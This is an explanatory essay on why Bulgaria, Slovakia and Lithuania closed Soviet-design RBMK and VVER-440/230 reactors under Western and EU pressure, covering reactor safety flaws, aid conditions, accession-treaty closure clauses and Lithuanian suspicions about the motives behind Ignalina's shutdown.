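# Foreign pressure to close Soviet-design nuclear reactors, and the motives suspected behind it

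## Which reactors did other governments want closed, and what made them dangerous?

Between 2002 and 2009, Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania shut down eight working nuclear reactors of Soviet design because the European Union (EU) had made closure a condition of membership. Western governments had wanted these reactors shut since the early 1990s. A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine had exploded in April 1986, and after the collapse of communism foreign inspectors gave alarming accounts of other plants in the region. Many people in the three countries doubted that safety was the only reason for the pressure and suspected commercial motives involving electricity markets and reactor sales.

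The strength of that suspicion depends partly on how dangerous the reactors were, and the danger differed between the two types. Lithuania's Ignalina plant had RBMK reactors, the same type as Chernobyl. Kozloduy in Bulgaria and Bohunice in Slovakia had the VVER-440/230, the first standard Soviet version of the pressurized water reactor that most Western countries use.

### How a reactor makes power

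A power reactor uses the heat from splitting uranium nuclei to make steam, which drives a turbine. Each nucleus that splits also releases a few neutrons, particles that can split further nuclei and keep a chain reaction going. Slow neutrons are far better at splitting nuclei, so most designs include a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. A coolant, usually water, carries the heat away from the fuel. Operators regulate the power with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and pushing all the rods in stops the chain reaction. One reactor and its turbines make up a unit, and a plant may have several units.

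A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down, because the fragments of split nuclei are radioactive and warm the fuel as they decay. Water has to keep flowing past the fuel long after shutdown, and the pumps that move the water need electricity. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. The fuel's metal cladding is the first barrier between the radioactive material and the outside world, and the closed circuit of vessel and pipes that holds the cooling water is the second. Most Western plants also have a containment, a strong, sealed building meant to hold everything in if the other barriers fail.

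### The RBMK and Chernobyl

According to *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001), a study of Western pressure over these plants, Soviet engineers developed the RBMK from military reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and for that reason the Soviet Union never exported it to Eastern Europe. Its fuel sits in vertical tubes that run through a huge stack of graphite. Water boils inside the tubes, and the graphite serves as the moderator. No other power reactor in the world uses this combination, according to *RBMK Reactors* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

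The water in an RBMK absorbs some neutrons. When it boils away, the chain reaction loses an absorber but keeps its graphite moderator, so the power can rise and boil more water. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and they call this effect a positive void coefficient. In a VVER, the water is also the moderator, so losing it slows the reaction, as the Argonne National Laboratory's *Soviet Nuclear Power Plant Designs* explains.

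The size of the effect became known only after the accident. The fullest account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a panel of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna. RBMK design documents gave the void coefficient as negative. Later calculations confirmed this for a reactor with fresh fuel, but with the usual mix of new and part-used fuel, a complete loss of water would have raised reactivity by four to five times the "delayed neutron fraction". This is the small share of neutrons that emerge some time after a nucleus splits, and their delay makes the reaction slow enough to control. An increase in reactivity larger than this fraction lets the reaction multiply without them, too fast to control.

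Inserting the emergency rods could add to a rise in power. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below it, and when the rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite at the bottom of the core. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water and briefly raised the power there. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect at Ignalina in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes but made none, apparently because many specialists thought the conditions needed to produce the effect would never occur.

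The RBMK also lacked a full containment. Separate strong compartments enclosed parts of the cooling circuit, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes. If more than two burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear the remaining tubes apart.

On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were running a test on a turbine generator as it slowed down. The reactor had spent about 11 hours at half power, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. Thermal power then fell to 30 megawatts. The test plan called for 700, but the operators could raise it only to 200, with almost all the control rods withdrawn, so they changed the plan and continued. They could not easily check how little control-rod absorber remained in the core, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres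 from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each reading. Nobody had taught them that the figure mattered for safety.

The water entering the core was now close to boiling. When the operators shut off the turbine, the four pumps it powered slowed, more of the water turned to steam, and the reaction began to accelerate. The emergency rods started down from the top of the core. Seconds later the reactor had destroyed itself. The IAEA panel thought the rods were probably a decisive contributor but conceded that nobody may ever know for certain. It added that this hardly mattered, since any of several weaknesses could have caused much the same accident.

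In August 1986 Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that the operators were almost entirely to blame. The panel accepted this at first but took much of it back in 1992. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. The panel still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", but it put more weight on the reactor's design and on a Soviet regulator that lacked independence. This mattered well beyond Chernobyl because every other RBMK shared the design.

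By that August the Soviet authorities had reported 31 deaths, 203 people with acute radiation sickness and 135,000 evacuees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Fallout had drifted across much of Europe. Monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days after the explosion, before Moscow announced the accident.

### The VVER-440/230

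In a VVER, high pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling. The hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. Because of this design, inspectors were concerned about whether the plant could keep its fuel cool and contain its radioactivity after something broke, not about a runaway like the one that destroyed Chernobyl's Unit 4.

Soviet designers of the early 1960s assumed that the main pipes of the VVER-440 model 230 would not fail. The emergency cooling could make up for a break equivalent to a hole 32 millimetres wide, but the circuit's largest pipes were 500 millimetres wide. Instead of a containment, the plant had compartments that leaked badly. These findings come from the IAEA's *Ranking of safety issues for WWER-440 model 230 nuclear power plants* (1992; WWER is another spelling of VVER), which followed inspections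 of all ten working reactors of the type in 1991. The inspectors recorded about 1,300 shortcomings and grouped them into some 100 issues. They rated 60 of these as high safety concerns, including 15 in the top category, which called for immediate action.

Many of the 60 concerned backup equipment that could fail together with the equipment it backed up. Emergency pumps stood close to the main pumps in the same turbine hall, and cables for duplicate systems shared trays. Fires at Greifswald in East Germany in 1975 and in Armenia in 1982 showed that one fire could disable the normal means of cooling a reactor, though neither damaged the fuel. The steam generators of a VVER-440/230 hold enough water to absorb heat for at least six hours with no other cooling, a strength the IAEA acknowledged.

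The steel vessel around the fuel was a separate problem. Years of neutron bombardment make the steel less tough, which is called embrittlement. This happens in Western reactors too, but the early VVER-440 vessels were especially prone to it. Muellner (2022), in a webinar on nuclear power, attributed this to steel with many impurities and the lack of an inner stainless-steel lining. Below a certain temperature, called the transition temperature, vessel steel cracks instead of bending. This temperature was under 0°C in a new vessel, but by the early 1990s it had passed 150°C in some plants, in the weld at the height of the core.

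A brittle reactor vessel is vulnerable to pressurized thermal shock, which occurs when a fault suddenly chills the vessel while it is under high pressure. A steam valve may stick open and draw off heat too fast, or a pipe may leak and set off emergency pumps that inject cold water. The inner face of the vessel wall cools, but the hot steel behind it keeps it from shrinking freely, which puts the inner face under tension. The pressure inside the vessel adds to that tension. Tough steel can withstand this, but in brittle steel a small existing crack may grow far enough to split the vessel, and no emergency system could then reliably keep the fuel covered with water.

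*Item A-49*, a note by the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes such an event as improbable because it also requires several failures and operator mistakes. Milder forerunners have happened, however. At Bohunice in 1984, a valve that lets steam bypass the turbine opened by itself and overcooled the second unit. Operators could slow embrittlement by putting dummy fuel elements at the edge of the core. They could also try to reverse it by annealing, or heating the vessel to restore its toughness, but in 1992 the IAEA did not yet consider that treatment sufficiently proven.

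### Upgradable and non-upgradable

When the Soviet Union broke up, 26 reactors of the two types were running. The table follows the count in Van Oudenaren.

| Country | RBMK | VVER-440/230 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11 | 4 |
| Ukraine | 3 | – |
| Lithuania | 2 | – |
| Bulgaria | – | 4 |
| Slovakia | – | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

The RBMKs stood at five sites. Six more VVER-440/230s, four at Greifswald and two in Armenia, had already shut down. There were also 32 later VVERs, 14 of the VVER-440/213 model and 18 of the larger VVER-1000. None of the Soviet types fully met international standards, but Western experts generally called only the RBMK and the VVER-440/230 "high risk".

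Western policy in effect sorted the reactors into two groups. The later VVERs were considered upgradable and would get substantial help to keep running. The VVER-1000 already had a containment much like those of Western plants, and Finland had built two VVER-440/213s with a containment and Western control equipment, which showed that the design could be improved. RBMKs and VVER-440/230s were considered non-upgradable and would get cheap, quick improvements, then close as soon as practical.

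"Non-upgradable" covered two different judgements. Western experts believed that modifications could reduce the RBMK's flaw but never remove it. They did not think the VVER-440/230 had an inherent flaw of that kind, but it lacked equipment that could in principle be added. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*, the EU's position was that neither type could reach internationally acceptable standards "at reasonable cost". For the VVER-440/230, then, the verdict was partly economic. It was also somewhat circular. The IAEA had pointed out that some of the repairs would make sense only for a plant with many years ahead of it, so a unit due to close early would not get them, and the lack of those repairs would remain a reason to close it.

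The states that ran the reactors had asked for the IAEA's review, and its stated purpose was to help them set priorities for repairs. It did not settle whether the reactors should be closed permanently. In 1991 the agency told Bulgaria that it was imprudent to run the Kozloduy reactors in the condition its inspectors had found, but this was a judgement on the plant's condition and management, and many of the problems could be fixed without closing the reactors permanently.

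Engineers in the East defended both types. The Russian nuclear industry maintained that the right technical fixes could make an RBMK as safe as any other reactor. It won considerable Western agreement on the narrower question of whether Chernobyl could happen again. GRS, the German reactor safety institute, concluded in 1996 that changes at every operating RBMK had made a repeat "virtually impossible", and Argonne National Laboratory reported a similar general view. But GRS still found the plants deficient in many ways, and the reactors still lacked containments.

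The case for the VVER-440/230 rested on its sturdiness. *VVER-440 Model 230*, a profile by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes it as in some respects "more forgiving" than Western designs, because it had a large volume of water and six cooling loops, where Western plants have two, three or four. By 1992 reactors of this type had run for about 160 reactor-years and spent less time out of service than many others, as the IAEA acknowledged in its bulletin. That record is decent evidence of reliability in ordinary running, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Even if each reactor had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a large pipe break or a cracked vessel, which is far too high, 160 reactor-years without one would be unsurprising.

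The two sides argued about the vessel in Sofia in October 1995, when they met to discuss whether Kozloduy's Unit 1 should restart. Gidropress, the Russian design bureau, argued from calculations and from examination of other vessels that the reactor could safely run for about 12 months before anyone sampled the vessel's steel. The German and French safety institutes wanted the samples first. The IAEA's *Meeting in Sofia Concerning the Restart of Kozloduy Unit 1* (1995) reports that the plant's operator had proposed running the reactor at steady power for about six months, with extra operator training and preparations for sampling afterwards, and that Bulgaria's regulator had made this programme a condition of approving the restart. Nobody at the meeting had shown that the vessel was unsafe. They disagreed about whether the plant had to prove it safe before running the reactor, and an engineer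 could honestly take either side. A longer dispute of the same sort later arose over Kozloduy's newer Units 3 and 4.

### Who decides

In the early 1990s, other governments' strongest ground for interfering was that fallout lands on people who had no say in how the plant was run, but this gave them no legal power to interfere. At the end of the Sofia meeting, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety said that the decision on restarting Unit 1 belonged to the Bulgarian authorities. The chairman of Bulgaria's atomic energy committee told a newspaper more bluntly that "no one is entitled to state and set any deadlines" for the reactor.

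The main treaty on the subject, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), reflects the same view. States adopted it in June of that year, and every country with Soviet-built reactors eventually joined. Its preamble recognises that accidents can have effects across borders and reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Each member must have a licensing system and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Under Article 6, it must review its existing reactors as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a reactor cannot be upgraded, the state should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible.

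That comes close to what Western governments were asking for, but the state that owns the reactor decides whether the condition applies. It may also consider its "whole energy context" and the social and economic impact when it sets the date. This gave some countries a lot of leeway, because nuclear plants supplied 55% of Lithuania's electricity and 25% of Ukraine's in the early 1990s, according to Berke in *Safety of Soviet-Designed Reactors*.

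Members can question one another's safety reports in confidential debates at review meetings, which take place at least every three years. Neighbouring states are entitled to information for emergency planning and to consultation about any proposed plant likely to affect them. If members disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 obliges them to consult one another but provides no further step. The treaty has no court, and no member can order another to close a reactor. A government that wanted a reactor across the border closed had to get the owner to agree, and from 1992 the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, used money to seek such agreements.

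## How did outside governments obtain promises to close the reactors?

Western countries were already giving aid for Soviet-design reactors when the G7 leaders met in Munich in July 1992, but they ran their programmes separately. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, sent money through PHARE, its aid programme for Central and Eastern Europe, and TACIS, the equivalent for the former Soviet Union, while individual governments had their own projects. Donors knew too little about one another's work and duplicated some of it. According to the European Commission's *TACIS Annual Report from the Commission* (1993), an accident at a nuclear plant near St Petersburg early that spring made better coordination more urgent. The G7 took up the subject at Munich.

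### Munich and the Nuclear Safety Account

The G7's *Economic Declaration* (1992) offered the countries concerned a "multilateral programme of action". In Van Oudenaren's account, donors would pay in the short term for better operation, technical improvements and stronger regulation. In the longer term, they would examine whether other energy sources and more efficient use of electricity could replace the less safe plants, and whether newer plants were worth upgrading. The G7 leaders did not make this help conditional on closure, and they acknowledged that each state was "itself responsible for the safety of its nuclear power plants". They also proposed a new fund for urgent work that no donor's own programme covered.

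That fund became the Nuclear Safety Account. It opened in February 1993 at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments had founded two years earlier to help former communist countries build market economies. The G7 countries, the EU and several smaller European states have all paid into it, according to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*. The European Community gave ECU 20 million, the largest single contribution according to CORDIS's official notice of the payment, *ECU 20 million for nuclear safety*. (The ECU was the accounting unit that the euro replaced, one for one, in 1999.)

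The account made grants for work that could make a reactor safer within a few years. Finishing a newer reactor or building other power stations cost far more than donors would give away, so they offered loans for those projects, including a credit line of ECU 1.1 billion from Euratom, the Community's nuclear arm. Lenders wanted evidence that the borrower could repay, which was hard to provide when nobody knew how much electricity these countries would need or what it would sell for.

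Outside governments sought closure promises because repairing a reactor makes it safer but also more attractive to keep. Van Oudenaren describes Western governments as caught between two groups. Opponents of nuclear power, mostly in the West, wanted to block aid for completing or upgrading any reactor. Supporters of nuclear power in the recipient countries were ready to take money for newer reactors and keep running the old ones. Governments could answer both groups by giving aid only in exchange for a promise to close the oldest reactors.

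The Community stated this explicitly when it approved its own contribution. According to the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 March 1994 on the conclusion of an Agreement* (1994), equipment and other material help for RBMKs and VVER-440/230s "must always be conditional on the existence or the preparation of a plan" for closing them early. This condition was loose enough that a government still preparing its plan could qualify. Recipients also had to have an independent safety authority, save energy and move towards realistic electricity prices. By July 1994 the G7 leaders were openly committed to "an early closure of high risk reactors", according to *Nuclear safety* (1994), the G7's statement from its Naples summit.

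### What Bulgaria and Lithuania promised

Bulgaria received the account's first grant and was the first country to accept explicit closure conditions in exchange for Western aid. Under an agreement of June 1993, it received ECU 24 million for Kozloduy's four VVER-440/230s. The money paid for fire protection, inspection of critical parts, better control-room equipment and an emergency system for feeding water to the steam generators. In return, the government promised to shut Units 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and Units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998, as part of an overall electricity plan to restrain demand and find power elsewhere.

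Lithuania's agreement, signed in February 1994, was worth ECU 33 million and paid for fire protection, a training simulator and environmental monitoring equipment at Ignalina. A country that got 88% of its electricity from one plant could not promise to close it within four years, and Western governments never seriously pressed for that. Lithuania instead accepted three limits:

- Both units would undergo an in-depth safety assessment by the middle of 1996.
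- Unit 1 could run beyond 30 June 1998 only if it obtained a new licence. The decision would rest on a check by independent experts and a study of future energy demand and the cost of further upgrades.
- Neither unit would run beyond the point at which its fuel channels needed replacing.

The tubes that hold an RBMK's fuel, called channels, wear out before the rest of the reactor, and an operator that replaces them can run the reactor for many more years. The donors ruled out replacement, which tied each unit's closure to its physical condition, so no later government could postpone it by revising its forecast of electricity demand. But the donors could only estimate that the channels would wear out sometime between 1998 and 2004, and it was still technically possible for Lithuania to break its promise and replace them.

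Slovakia turned down a much larger offer. Its government wanted to finish two later VVERs at Mochovce, where construction had stopped in 1990 for lack of money. In early 1995 the EBRD was prepared to lend 412.5 million German marks for the work on six conditions, including that Slovakia shut both units of Bohunice V1 by 2000 and raise electricity prices. The bank's directors signalled in March that they would go ahead, but the Slovaks withdrew their request at the last minute, mainly because of those two conditions. Later that year they chose finance from the Russian government and two Czech banks, which left Bohunice running. The size of the Western offer was therefore not the only problem, because a borrower with another lender could get new reactors without closing its old ones.

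### Why the promises did not hold

In March 1996 the French and German reactor safety institutes said in a joint statement, quoted by Van Oudenaren, that a few years earlier they had been confident the least safe plants would soon close. They now expected the plants' owners to keep them running "for as long as possible".

Part of the trouble was that donors paid quickly because safety work was urgent. This left them with no later instalments to withhold from a government that changed its mind.

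The repairs also gave the owners more to lose from closure. Bulgaria's state electricity company, NEK, put the cost of the whole short-term programme at Kozloduy at ECU 125.1 million. The EBRD grant covered ECU 24 million of this and PHARE another ECU 30 million. NEK paid ECU 57.8 million itself and did not want to write that off within four years. Slovakia's state utility spent about $180 million upgrading Bohunice V1 between 1996 and 1999, and its plant managers said unofficially that the reactors would have to run past their planned shutdown dates to earn the money back. Even leaving aside the money already spent, an upgraded reactor can produce cheap electricity for years, and the upgrades weaken the safety argument for closing it. Van Oudenaren suggests that Western aid may have led these countries to plan longer lives for their reactors than they would have had under communism.

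The wording of the agreements helped governments that wanted to delay. Bulgaria had promised closure as part of a wider plan to replace the electricity. In March 1998 the head of its state energy committee said that Units 1–4 would have to stay in service until Units 5 and 6 had been modernised, in 2004 or 2005. The EBRD agreed to a postponement the following month. Lithuania's 1994 energy plan allowed Ignalina to run until 2005–2010 if it received further upgrades. Van Oudenaren considers this technically consistent with the grant agreement, though it clashed with what the donors wanted.

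Lithuania carried out the safety assessment, the first of its kind for any RBMK. An international panel that monitored the work for the EBRD reported in February 1997 that neither the plant's managers nor the Lithuanian regulator fully understood their responsibilities for fixing the problems found. It advised against restarting either reactor after maintenance later that year unless they settled key safety issues. The plant responded with a new improvement programme, and a new national energy strategy treated Ignalina as the cheapest source of electricity for as long as it lasted. The donors extended the licensing deadline for Unit 1 by almost a year, to May 1999. Lithuania would not rule out replacing the unit's fuel channels.

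Elections also affected these promises. The Socialists returned to power in Bulgaria after the December 1994 election, and by mid-1995 officials were saying that Units 1 and 2 could run until 2004 and Units 3 and 4 until 2010–2012. One Bulgarian commentator called the previous government's signature on the EBRD agreement "an act of national nihilism". In October 1995 Bulgaria restarted Unit 1, although the G7 ambassadors had asked it to do more tests first.

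The G7 based its approach on a mistaken forecast. It expected the former communist countries to end energy subsidies, which would raise prices and reduce demand. Governments choosing power stations on commercial grounds would then no longer want the oldest reactors. But reform was slower than expected, and populist governments resisted raising prices. Van Oudenaren observes that the number of reactors each country had in 1989–1991 became a minimum that no government wanted to go below.

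Western governments narrowed their demands. The G7's *Nuclear Safety* (1996), a background paper for a summit in Moscow, refers to early closure for plants "that cannot be re-licensed" and no longer for whole types of reactor. Closure decisions were to follow the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which leaves them to the state that owns the plant.

The grants helped improve the operation of Kozloduy's Units 1–4. IAEA missions found the improvements significant, although safety there still lagged behind international norms. Van Oudenaren therefore calls immediate repairs combined with continued pressure second best, less safe than closure by 1997–1998 but better than insisting on closure and giving little help in the meantime.

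### The prospect of membership

Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia all wanted to join the EU, and every existing member had to consent before a candidate could start negotiations and again before it could join. At first the EU made little use of this power to press for closing the reactors. In July 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its opinions on the applicants as part of a package called Agenda 2000. It urged Lithuania towards "rapid implementation of the programmed closure" of Ignalina. It asked Bulgaria for realistic programmes, "including closure where necessary". It expected the upgrades at Bohunice, in Slovakia, to bring safety closer to Community standards.

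In December 1997 the EU's leaders chose six countries to begin negotiations and left out Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, in Bulgaria's case for reasons that had little to do with reactors. Because membership was so distant, the Commission's opinion had little effect on Bulgarian nuclear policy. Austria twice threatened to block Slovakia's admission over the Mochovce nuclear plant, but the threat had little effect because Slovakia had poor prospects of early entry under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar.

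The demands became more specific in March 1998 with the Accession Partnerships, documents that listed what each candidate had to do to prepare for membership. One of Bulgaria's six short-term priorities was a realistic timetable for closing Kozloduy, in line with the 1993 agreement. Slovakia had to produce a closure programme for Bohunice V1 in the medium term. Anti-nuclear parties had entered government in Germany, Sweden and elsewhere, which strengthened the Commission's bargaining position. In June 1999 the EU's leaders told the Commission to examine nuclear safety in its next progress reports on the candidates, due that autumn. They would use those reports to decide which candidates to invite into a second round of negotiations.

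In September 1999, shortly before the reports came out, Lithuania promised to close Ignalina's Unit 1 by 2005, and Slovakia announced dates for Bohunice V1. The Commission then recommended inviting Bulgaria to negotiate on condition that it settle a timetable for Kozloduy. Bulgaria's prime minister, Ivan Kostov, had dismissed the demand for a firm timetable that spring as a "meaningless diktat", but his government settled one in late November. All three countries began negotiations in early 2000. The table compares the West's first terms with what the EU eventually obtained.

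| Reactors | First Western terms | Promise made in 1999 | Date in the accession treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1–2 | End of 1997 | By 2003 | Already closed, before 2003 |
| Kozloduy 3–4 | End of 1998 | By 2006 | 2006 |
| Bohunice V1, Unit 1 | 2000 (refused) | 2006 | 31 December 2006 |
| Bohunice V1, Unit 2 | 2000 (refused) | 2008 | 31 December 2008 |
| Ignalina 1 | New licence needed after June 1998; no new fuel channels | By 2005 | Before 2005 |
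| Ignalina 2 | No new fuel channels | None | 31 December 2009 |

The timing is strong evidence that the prospect of EU membership persuaded governments to close the reactors. Governments that had resisted for years gave way within about three months, just as a decision on their applications was due. But there were other influences. Slovak voters had removed Mečiar in September 1998, and the new government wanted better relations with the West and doubted that the country would need six or more reactors. Bulgaria was promised €200 million in grants by 2006 to help with decommissioning, along with a Euratom loan of €212.5 million to modernise Units 5 and 6. The EU set aside €210 million for Lithuania and €150 million for Slovakia up to 2003, according to a proposal by the European Commission (2004). Lithuania's share was more than six times its 1994 grant.

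The prospect of EU membership also gave prime ministers a reason to overrule the nuclear industry. A grant for repairs mainly concerned the industry, which had a strong incentive to take the money and keep its reactors, but exclusion from the EU would hurt the whole country. The EU could also use its leverage repeatedly, by holding up the start of negotiations, then their conclusion, and finally entry itself, whereas the donors of 1993 had given up their leverage in a single payment.

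The EU also had to make concessions, and it accepted closure dates for Kozloduy and Bohunice five to eight years later than the EBRD had sought. By late 1999 its members wanted the second group of candidates in the negotiations and did not want reactors alone to keep Bulgaria out. The delay does not settle whether these governments sincerely feared an accident. A skeptic could say that they would not have waited so long if they had, but the earlier dates had proved unobtainable and the reactors had received repairs in the meantime.

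Candidates for EU membership normally had to adopt existing EU law, but the EU had no binding standards for reactor safety at the time (Van Elsuwege, 2008, *The Uncertain Future of the Ignalina Nuclear Power Plant*). Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria therefore could not avoid closure by showing that their reactors met a legal standard, which gave critics of the demand firmer grounds for objecting.

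Van Oudenaren, writing in March 2001, judged that conditions on EU membership had worked better than conditions on money. He thought the early grants failed for the same reasons as much other conditional aid: politics on both sides interfered, the people who had to carry out the promises did not believe in them, and changes in one part of the economy depended on changes elsewhere that never happened. He attributed the EU's success partly to its power to dictate terms to applicants. He also saw the beginnings of real partnership, in which candidates helped set the criteria they had to meet and found it harder to dismiss the result.

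His praise was provisional because none of the eight reactors had closed yet. He recalled that when Spain was seeking entry, Margaret Thatcher advised its prime minister to get in first and renegotiate afterwards. He was unsure how the EU would enforce a country's promise to close its reactors if it joined with them still running.

### The closure clauses

The EU wrote the promises into the accession treaties. Lithuania held out longest over the terms. Its diplomats argued that they could not commit without firm guarantees of money, and the Ignalina issue remained unsettled until the last summit of the negotiations, in Copenhagen in December 2002. Lithuania had asked for €376 million for 2004–2006 and settled for €285 million, with a commitment to further help afterwards. Bulgaria's cabinet had accepted the closure of Kozloduy's Units 3 and 4 in its formal negotiating position in September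 2002, according to the national news agency BTA's report *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4, Meeting Precondition for EU* (2025).

Protocol 4 to the 2003 Act of Accession, which set the terms for joining the EU, deals only with Ignalina. In the preamble to the German text, the European Union's *Protokoll Nr. 4 über das Kernkraftwerk Ignalina in Litauen* (2003), Lithuania promises to close the plant in view of the EU's readiness to keep providing aid, which the parties call an expression of solidarity. The parties also recognised that closing the plant was an exceptional burden for a country of Lithuania's size and economic strength, as the Council of the European Union later restated in *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 1369/2013* (2013).

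In Protocol 9, Slovakia "commits to the closure" of the two Bohunice V1 units, one by the end of 2006 and the other by the end of 2008. The protocol also provides €90 million in EU funding for 2004–2006, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 549/2007* (2007). Bulgaria joined the EU later, under an act that the European Union (2005) agreed with Bulgaria and Romania. Article 30 of that act records that Units 1 and 2 of Kozloduy had already closed and commits Bulgaria to the "definitive closure" of Units 3 and 4 in 2006.

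These clauses had far more legal force than the grant agreements. As Van Elsuwege explains, a protocol to an accession treaty ranks equally with the EU's founding treaties. A member could change it only if every other member agreed and each country ratified the change. If Lithuania kept Ignalina running past the deadline, the Commission could take Lithuania to the European Court of Justice, or the EU could interrupt its aid. Lithuania could not challenge the closure there as unjustified, because the court had no power to review whether the clause was lawful.

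Protocol 4 contained a safeguard that let Lithuania ask the Commission for emergency measures until the end of 2012 if its energy supply was disrupted. But this applied "without any prejudice" to the article that set the closure dates. Van Elsuwege concluded that the safeguard might bring Lithuania more money or new power lines to its neighbours but could not keep the reactor open.

The clauses soon mattered, because Slovakia and Lithuania joined the EU in May 2004 with all four of their listed reactors still running, the situation Van Oudenaren had worried about. By early 2005 Slovakia faced questions about whether it would meet its closure dates. The Slovak Spectator (2005) reported that in March the economy minister, Pavol Rusko, assured his Austrian counterpart that Slovakia would not breach the treaty, and that the country declared it would not seek to change the text. Bulgaria had less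 opportunity to renegotiate as a member, because it had to close Units 3 and 4 in 2006, before it joined on 1 January 2007. A European Commission staff paper (2011) confirmed that all three countries kept their commitments. Lithuania shut down Ignalina's second unit on 31 December 2009, the last day the treaty allowed.

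## Why did Lithuania close Ignalina, and what did Lithuanians suspect?

Lithuania closed Ignalina because its governments wanted EU membership more than they wanted to keep the plant. Many of its politicians never accepted that the reactors were too dangerous to run, and some openly doubted the EU's reasons for demanding closure. Yet in 1988, when Lithuania was still part of the Soviet Union, thousands of people had demonstrated against the plant as a threat to the nation's survival. In 2002 the country's president was resisting EU pressure to set a closing date for the second of its two reactors.

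### A Soviet project and the movement against it

Soviet planners meant Ignalina to supply the north-west of the union, including Belarus and the Kaliningrad region, and Lithuania's government had very little say. The plan was for four RBMK reactors of 1,500 megawatts each, 50% more powerful than those at Chernobyl. Unit 1 began supplying electricity at the end of 1983 and Unit 2 in August 1987, sixteen months after the Chernobyl accident. *Symbolic power* (Elliott and Cook, 2004), a study of what the plant came to mean to Lithuanians, reports that the planners quietly dropped the fourth reactor in 1984 because Lithuanian scientists had warned that the nearby lake could not cool four without significant harm to the local environment.

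The plant stood in a popular lakeside resort area. Most of its workers were Russians, who lived in Sniečkus (now Visaginas), a new town the Soviet army had built for them. Many Lithuanians believed Moscow was using such projects to dilute the native population. The historian Alfred Erich Senn, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A Lesson for Greens in Baltics* (1991), wrote that the names of the plant and the town became "code words for the nationality problem".

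In late 1987 environmentalists founded a club called Žemyna to stop the expansion of the Ignalina plant. They argued that a meltdown could make all of Lithuania uninhabitable and so end it as a nation, according to the historian Per Högselius in Baltic Worlds' *The country of mountains of black ash* (2008). When Sąjūdis, the movement that led the country to independence, formed in June 1988, many of its prominent figures came from Žemyna. A month later Algirdas Brazauskas, a senior Communist official, told a Sąjūdis rally that the government had cut funding for further construction at Ignalina, according to Draugas' *Retracing Lithuania's Steps Toward Independence*. That September about 15,000 people formed a human ring around the site.

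Accounts differ on when construction of the third unit stopped. Wegmarshaus, in *Das Freie Litauen*, a recent German-language study of the closure, gives 30 August 1988, before the human ring, while Elliott and Cook give 1989. Either way, Moscow gave in while it still ruled Lithuania, and the independence movement learned that protest could work.

### Was the protest about the reactors?

The American political scientist Jane Dawson studied the anti-nuclear movements of the late Soviet period through interviews and activists' own archives, and observed some of them firsthand until 1995. In *Eco-Nationalism* (1996), she concluded that anti-nuclear activism was mainly a surrogate for nationalism. Openly opposing Soviet rule was risky even under Gorbachev's reforms. Campaigning about reactor safety was less dangerous, and it allowed activists to build networks and revive a sense of national identity.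 Jonas Tamulis, a leader of the Lithuanian Greens, told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that the environment "looked like an innocuous issue" and that activists were partly testing what the authorities would allow.

Dawson's thesis also explains why the movement faded after independence although both reactors were still running. Another explanation is that independence changed who benefited from the plant and who would pay for closing it, so people who sincerely feared the reactors could still conclude that the country could not afford to shut them. Vytautas Statulevičius, a mathematician and physicist who had helped found the Green movement, said of Ignalina in 1991 that "now it belongs to us". Tamulis still regarded the plant as a problem but thought Lithuania could not close it, because Latvia, Belarus and Kaliningrad depended on its electricity and the government had nothing to offer the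 workers if they had to leave.

A conference paper, *This Ain't Mere Eco-Nationalism* (2014), disputes Dawson more directly. It draws on archives and interviews with surviving founders to show that the three earliest Lithuanian environmental groups, Žemyna, Aukuras and Atgaja, held distinct and conflicting ideas about nature. Hidden nationalism does not explain those differences well. Högselius takes Dawson's thesis further than the evidence supports when he writes that the movement's leaders were never particularly interested in closing Ignalina. Some Lithuanian Greens were still calling for closure in 2002, when closure was unpopular and had nothing to do with getting rid of the Russians.

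Dawson's argument still helps explain the later resentment of Brussels. If she is even partly right, much of the anger in 1988 was about a distant capital deciding for Lithuanians without asking them. The EU wanted the opposite of what Moscow had wanted, but outsiders were again deciding Ignalina's future. Elliott and Cook observe that people who had just escaped policies imposed by the Soviet Union were proud of their independence, and that some saw the EU as a new external threat. People could therefore resent the EU's demand without any evidence that it was hiding its motives.

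### How the plant became a national asset

Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and Moscow responded by blockading its fuel supplies. Ignalina helped the country get through the blockade, although Soviet troops and KGB officers guarded the plant and it stayed under Soviet jurisdiction until August 1991. Elliott and Cook name the blockade as one reason opposition to nuclear power disappeared. Another was a series of faults at Ignalina, which made people worry more about power cuts than about radiation. By then, several leading anti-nuclear campaigners had joined the government, which for a time even planned more nuclear power.

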